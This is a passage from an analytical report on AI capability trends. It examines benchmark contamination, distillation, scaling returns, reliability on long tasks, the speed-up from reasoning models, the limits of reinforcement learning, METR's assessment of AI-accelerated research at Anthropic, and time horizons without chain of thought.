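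All these direct estimates describe repeating, at lower cost, what another model has already done. They do not measure how much the leading developers benefit from better methods when reaching a capability for the first time.

### How contamination and distillation affect the trends

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, word for word or as close paraphrases. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of a benchmark's questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the questions. It then scores $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.85$, or 85 percent.

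Where accuracy grows slowly with size, a leak that adds five points to a model's score has the same effect as a large increase in parameters. On GPQA, the dense Qwen3.5 models gain about 2.4 points for each doubling in size between 9B and 27B. At that rate, a five-point leak would make a 9B model score like a 38B model. An analyst would conclude that the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy had fallen fourfold, even though the model's ability had not changed.

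Contamination distorts the trend over time if it raises the scores of later or smaller models more than those of other models. An equal increase would mostly cancel out. Both biases are plausible, because benchmark questions spread across the web as they age and developers of small models compete on the same few published tests. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data for many base models now includes fine-tuning data, which can contain test material, and that some developers optimise too heavily for benchmarks. They propose using newly written tests. None of the estimates above corrects for contamination, which is more likely to have made the yearly rates too high than too low.

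Distillation produces real gains in small models, but their recorded training compute omits the compute used to train the larger models they learn from. Suppose one company trains a frontier model with $10^{25}$ FLOPs, and a year later another company trains a small model on the frontier model's answers with $10^{23}$. If both models reach the same score, the recorded training compute has fallen 100-fold, although the second company could not have done this without the first. The 100-fold figure is right for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but far too high for estimating how much training methods have improved.

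Distillation can also make small models look closer to the frontier than they are, because a small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions learns its methods but not its rare facts. The small model may match an older, larger model on AIME but do much worse on questions about obscure facts, and an average over popular reasoning benchmarks would not show this gap.

The evidence on how much distillation has contributed is mixed. When Xiao and colleagues compared compressed base models with the larger models they were made from, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original, perhaps because the others had too little training after compression. Distilled reasoning models such as Qwen3-4B have since done much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate and gets similar results when it includes them. But developers often do not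 disclose whether they trained on another model's output, so the main estimate probably still includes some distilled models.

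## What the trends imply for forecasts of AI capability

In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, each added parameter raises capability by less than the one before. Laber and colleagues see this as a potential limit on making AI more capable simply by making models larger. AI progress from year to year depends on much more than model size, so this trend alone is not enough to forecast a slowdown.

### From diminishing returns to slower progress

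For addition, the capability measure ν grows with parameter count to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplies ν by 1.61. A developer that doubles the size of its models every year would therefore raise ν by 61 percent a year, for example from 100 to 161, then 260, then 420. Each added parameter raises ν by less than the one before, but the yearly percentage gain stays constant as long as size grows exponentially.

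If the training data grow in proportion to the parameters, doubling both takes four times the training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, just enough to double both annually. If compute only doubled each year, parameters could grow 1.41-fold and ν would rise by 27 percent. Progress from size alone therefore depends heavily on fast growth in training compute, and this part of the argument for a slowdown is sound.

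The assumption that size drives most of the progress is weaker. Comparing model sizes within a family helps isolate the effect of size because the training recipe stays nearly fixed. But from one year to the next, developers also improve the data, the reinforcement learning and the tools that models can use. For example, a model that can run code can add 500 numbers with a single line of code, provided it copies the numbers correctly.

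The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough idea of how much these other changes matter. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into this single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.0 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 147.2, so 11 times the parameters brought 3.2 points. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so this difference in size was worth about 12 weeks of progress. (Both scores are uncertain by a few points, so the true figure could be twice as large or close to zero.)

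DeepSeek's updates to its V4 models affected their scores more than size did. V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and its August version scored 155.2. V4 Flash has less than a fifth of Pro's parameters, but after three months of further work, its July version scored 154.4, about 5 points above the original Pro and less than a point below the updated one.

Laber and colleagues also point out that larger models did not give shorter correct answers, which could make it take longer to recover the cost of training them. This matters more for whether a large model is a good investment than for how capable the next generation will be. In some other families, the larger models do write less.

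### How small gains add up on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that shrinking gains on short questions can hide rapid progress on long tasks. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

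$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}.$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. Halving the error rate then doubles the length of the task.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising $p$ from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change the score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Task length can even grow exponentially while the gains in $p$ shrink toward zero. At 50 percent success, doubling the length from one step to two requires raising $p$ by 21 percentage points, from 50 to 70.7, while doubling it from 64 to 128 requires only about half a point, from 98.9 to 99.5. The feasible length also depends heavily on the required reliability. In the table, a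 model that can do 693 steps half the time can do only 10 if it has to succeed 99 percent of the time.

This argument does not refute Laber and colleagues' result, because ν already measures length. If errors are independent and no answer is right by luck, a model can add about 0.69ν numbers with 50 percent success, which is 18 numbers for the 1.5B model and 252 for the 70B model. Accuracy per number rises by only 3.4 points, from 96.3 to 99.7 percent, while the length rises 14-fold. The scaling exponent, also 0.69, describes growth in this length, so it already includes the compounding of small gains. The compounding argument works better against forecasts that infer a slowdown from short benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3.5 gained only 5 points between 9B and 397B.

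### When errors are not independent

To test how long models can keep executing a plan, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary facts, so the test isolated execution. They tested Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Gemma 3 models from 4B to 27B, all in direct mode.

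All the models except the two 4B ones got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Its accuracy per step must have averaged at most 95.5 percent, so it must have dropped along the way.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by editing the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text plausibly will also continue a run of mistakes. Larger size helped with long inputs but did not prevent self-conditioning. Models with over 200B parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the record was free of errors, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes.

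Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of the share of errors in the record. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models in direct mode.

Larger models still lasted for more turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing gains. They chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Their observation is compatible with an exponent of 0.69, which gives the same percentage gain for every doubling of size. The gains do diminish if measured per added parameter.

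Reasoning mattered much more than size when the models had to perform many steps in one turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99 percent accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.81 percent, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would be enough to explain an 18-fold difference in length.

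These per-step figures are only equivalents, since a reasoning model can find and fix its mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but catches nine out of ten errors, it can do 693 steps instead of 69 without getting better at any single step. The formula underestimates models that check their work and overestimates models that build on their own errors.

A more serious problem for forecasts is that real tasks mix easy and hard steps. Suppose a project has 100 routine steps that a model gets right 99.9 percent of the time, and one difficult step that it gets right 30 percent of the time. The model completes the project 27 percent of the time. Cutting the routine errors by 90 percent raises this only to 30 percent, while doubling the success rate on the hard step raises it to 54 percent. Gains in reliability compound when longer tasks consist of more of the same steps, but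 they help much less when longer tasks require something new, such as a better idea or a fact that the model did not store. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

### What changed when reasoning models arrived

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. These rates come from straight lines fitted to the scores of models that set a record when they came out, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

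The index jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose faster than the earlier 6 points a year. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap had grown to 18 points, so the initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of it.

There was also no slowdown within the reasoning period up to that point. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 150.0 with GPT-5, then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at just under 15 points a year in both periods. No model beat Fable 5 in the remaining two months of data, which left the record 2 points below the trend, within the expected scatter. Later comparisons need some care because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026.

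Part of the rise comes from using more computation per answer. Several of the record holders are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra computation on each question. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, which came out on the same day. But leaving out the Pro versions changes the trend only a little. OpenAI's standard models improved by about 12 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

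Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. On the ECI, a mathematics index and the nonprofit METR's time horizons, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. (A time horizon here is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.) The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data also fit a gradual acceleration.

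The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted these conditions in reinforcement learning, but notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and training can reward correct ones. A forecast for work that is hard to check should therefore assume a smaller speed-up.

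Reasoning models also may not have caused the whole change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated the date of the break from the data and found that the ECI rose 90 percent faster from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent from October 2024. These dates can easily be off by several months because so few models set records. But developers were also increasing reinforcement learning and computation per answer at around the same time, and the trend lines cannot separate these causes.

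### How much training compute reasoning replaces

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute a model without reasoning would need to match one with it. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score, using a series of models such as OpenAI's GPT family.
2. Find the amount of compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
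3. Divide that amount by the compute used for the corresponding non-reasoning model.

A reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain is how many times its training compute a comparison model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Across mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth.

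The gain depends on how many tokens the reasoning model uses as well as on its training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and 10 to 20 times as many again with it. Larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains. Epoch AI compared 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly equal parts of the gain to the training and to the longer thinking. These parts multiply, so a total gain of 10 would be the product of two factors of about 3.

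Training is a one-time cost, but the developer or user pays for the extra tokens with every answer. If a developer instead spent ten times the training compute on a larger direct model, splitting the increase evenly between parameters and data, the model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and cost about 3.2 times as much per token. The reasoning version of Sonnet writes 20 to 60 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so by this simple count each of its answers would cost 6 to 19 times as much as one from the larger model. Reasoning saves a great deal of training compute, but it can cost more overall if the model answers enough questions.

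The estimate of 10 is also very rough. It rests on the assumptions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training and that o1 was built on GPT-4o. It leaves out other improvements made between the paired models. The hypothetical training run would need more data than exists when the gain is large. On about 10 percent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, reasoning models were no better. They showed little advantage in creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken.

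This kind of gain comes only once, when a developer adds reasoning to a model that had none. For the index to keep rising at the faster rate, developers had to keep improving the reasoning, and in 2025 an obvious way to do that was more reinforcement learning.

### Limits on reinforcement learning

OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI pointed out in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that such growth could not last. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

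The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that reasoning training typically took between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, while the whole training of xAI's Grok 3 took more than $10^{26}$. The gap was a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. If compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 6 to 15 months.

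Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to a model's total training compute only while it was a small part of that total. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total by 9 percent if reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of training compute, but multiplies it by 5.5 if reinforcement learning starts at half.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the improvement from 100 times more computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in this training improves results only about as much as a 3.2-fold increase in reasoning tokens. Ord expects most further gains from this method to require many times more tokens per answer, and thus much higher running costs. In an online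 version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, he adds that training has brought some improvement at a fixed answer length, but not enough to drive AI progress. He concludes that advanced AI will take longer to arrive than many people expect.

Later results do not fit the expected slowdown well. The year that Epoch AI allowed for reasoning compute to catch up ended in May 2026, but the index was still on its faster trend in June. The best models' token use on the Artificial Analysis tests also did not grow overall between late 2025 and September 2026, so developers evidently found ways to get better results per token, at least on those tests.

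The strongest evidence of continued fast progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also reports that growth on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times with models from all developers included.

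Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of the estimate for Anthropic. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, it rose by 22.4 points a year, or 17.9 if the period runs to mid-August, when Fable 5 still held the record. These later rates are 1.4 to 1.7 times the earlier one. That is somewhat below METR's estimate, which also uses newer and unreleased models.

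Some of this acceleration came from catching up with OpenAI. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, while Fable 5 was almost a point ahead of the best OpenAI model. When the same calculation uses the best model from any developer, the rate after October 2025 is between 1.0 and 1.2 times the earlier rate. The public scores up to August are therefore good evidence against a slowdown, but weak evidence that the whole field has sped up again since reasoning models arrived.

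METR's findings are consistent with the forecast about compute, since growth in reinforcement-learning compute may well have slowed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. If that estimate is right, it would be a mistake to assume that growth in capability must slow when growth in compute does, because better methods can make up for the difference and AI now helps to develop them.

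METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the year ahead, though Globaia notes that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Time horizons could provide another test. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, half the original 7 months, and sketches a scenario in which the doubling time returns to 7 months by the end of 2026. But such a slowdown may be hard to detect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

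### Capability with and without written reasoning

A model that answers immediately can use only what its weights compute in a few passes, while one that writes a chain of thought can also use thousands of intermediate results. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured what models can do without a chain of thought in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They tested 14 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer.

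Ward and colleagues measured or estimated how long a person would need to answer each question with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve relating this time to each model's success rate, and defined the model's time horizon as the time at which it succeeded 50 percent of the time. The horizon was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled every 373 days since 2019. The original study of time horizons with reasoning found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

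The difference between the two doubling times is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes the faster trend's 182 days. The faster trend also comes from software work, while the 43 benchmarks cover many subjects, including factual recall. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. A second measure avoids these estimates by counting the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve each question. On this measure, GPT-5.5 without reasoning could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. Reasoning models do not normally answer at once, so forcing them to do so probably lowers the results for recent models.

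The ECI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, but some answer without reasoning first. The table compares four such models with the trend for reasoning models and with the old trend for non-reasoning models, extended to their release dates.

| Direct model | Release | ECI score | Old trend, extended | Reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
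| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 136.4 | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.9 | 149.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | July 2025 | 139.0 | 138.1 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | 143.1 | 160.6 |

All four are within 3 points of the old trend, while their distance from the reasoning trend grew from 8 points to 17. Direct answers seem to have kept improving at about the old rate, so most of the acceleration comes from reasoning. However, the only evidence for 2026 is GPT-5.5 Instant, which may be smaller than GPT-5.5 or may reason briefly on some questions.

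The division between weights and tokens is somewhat imprecise. Training determines how well a model uses its tokens, so capability that appears only with reasoning can grow without longer answers. Developers can also move some of this capability into the weights through distillation, by training a direct model on a reasoning model's answers.

The distinction still matters for a forecast because, over two years, a horizon that doubles every 373 days grows about 4-fold, while one that doubles every 182 days grows about 16-fold. If written reasoning stopped getting more productive, the slower trend would be a reasonable guess for the remaining growth. Ward and colleagues extrapolate that trend to a horizon without reasoning of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.
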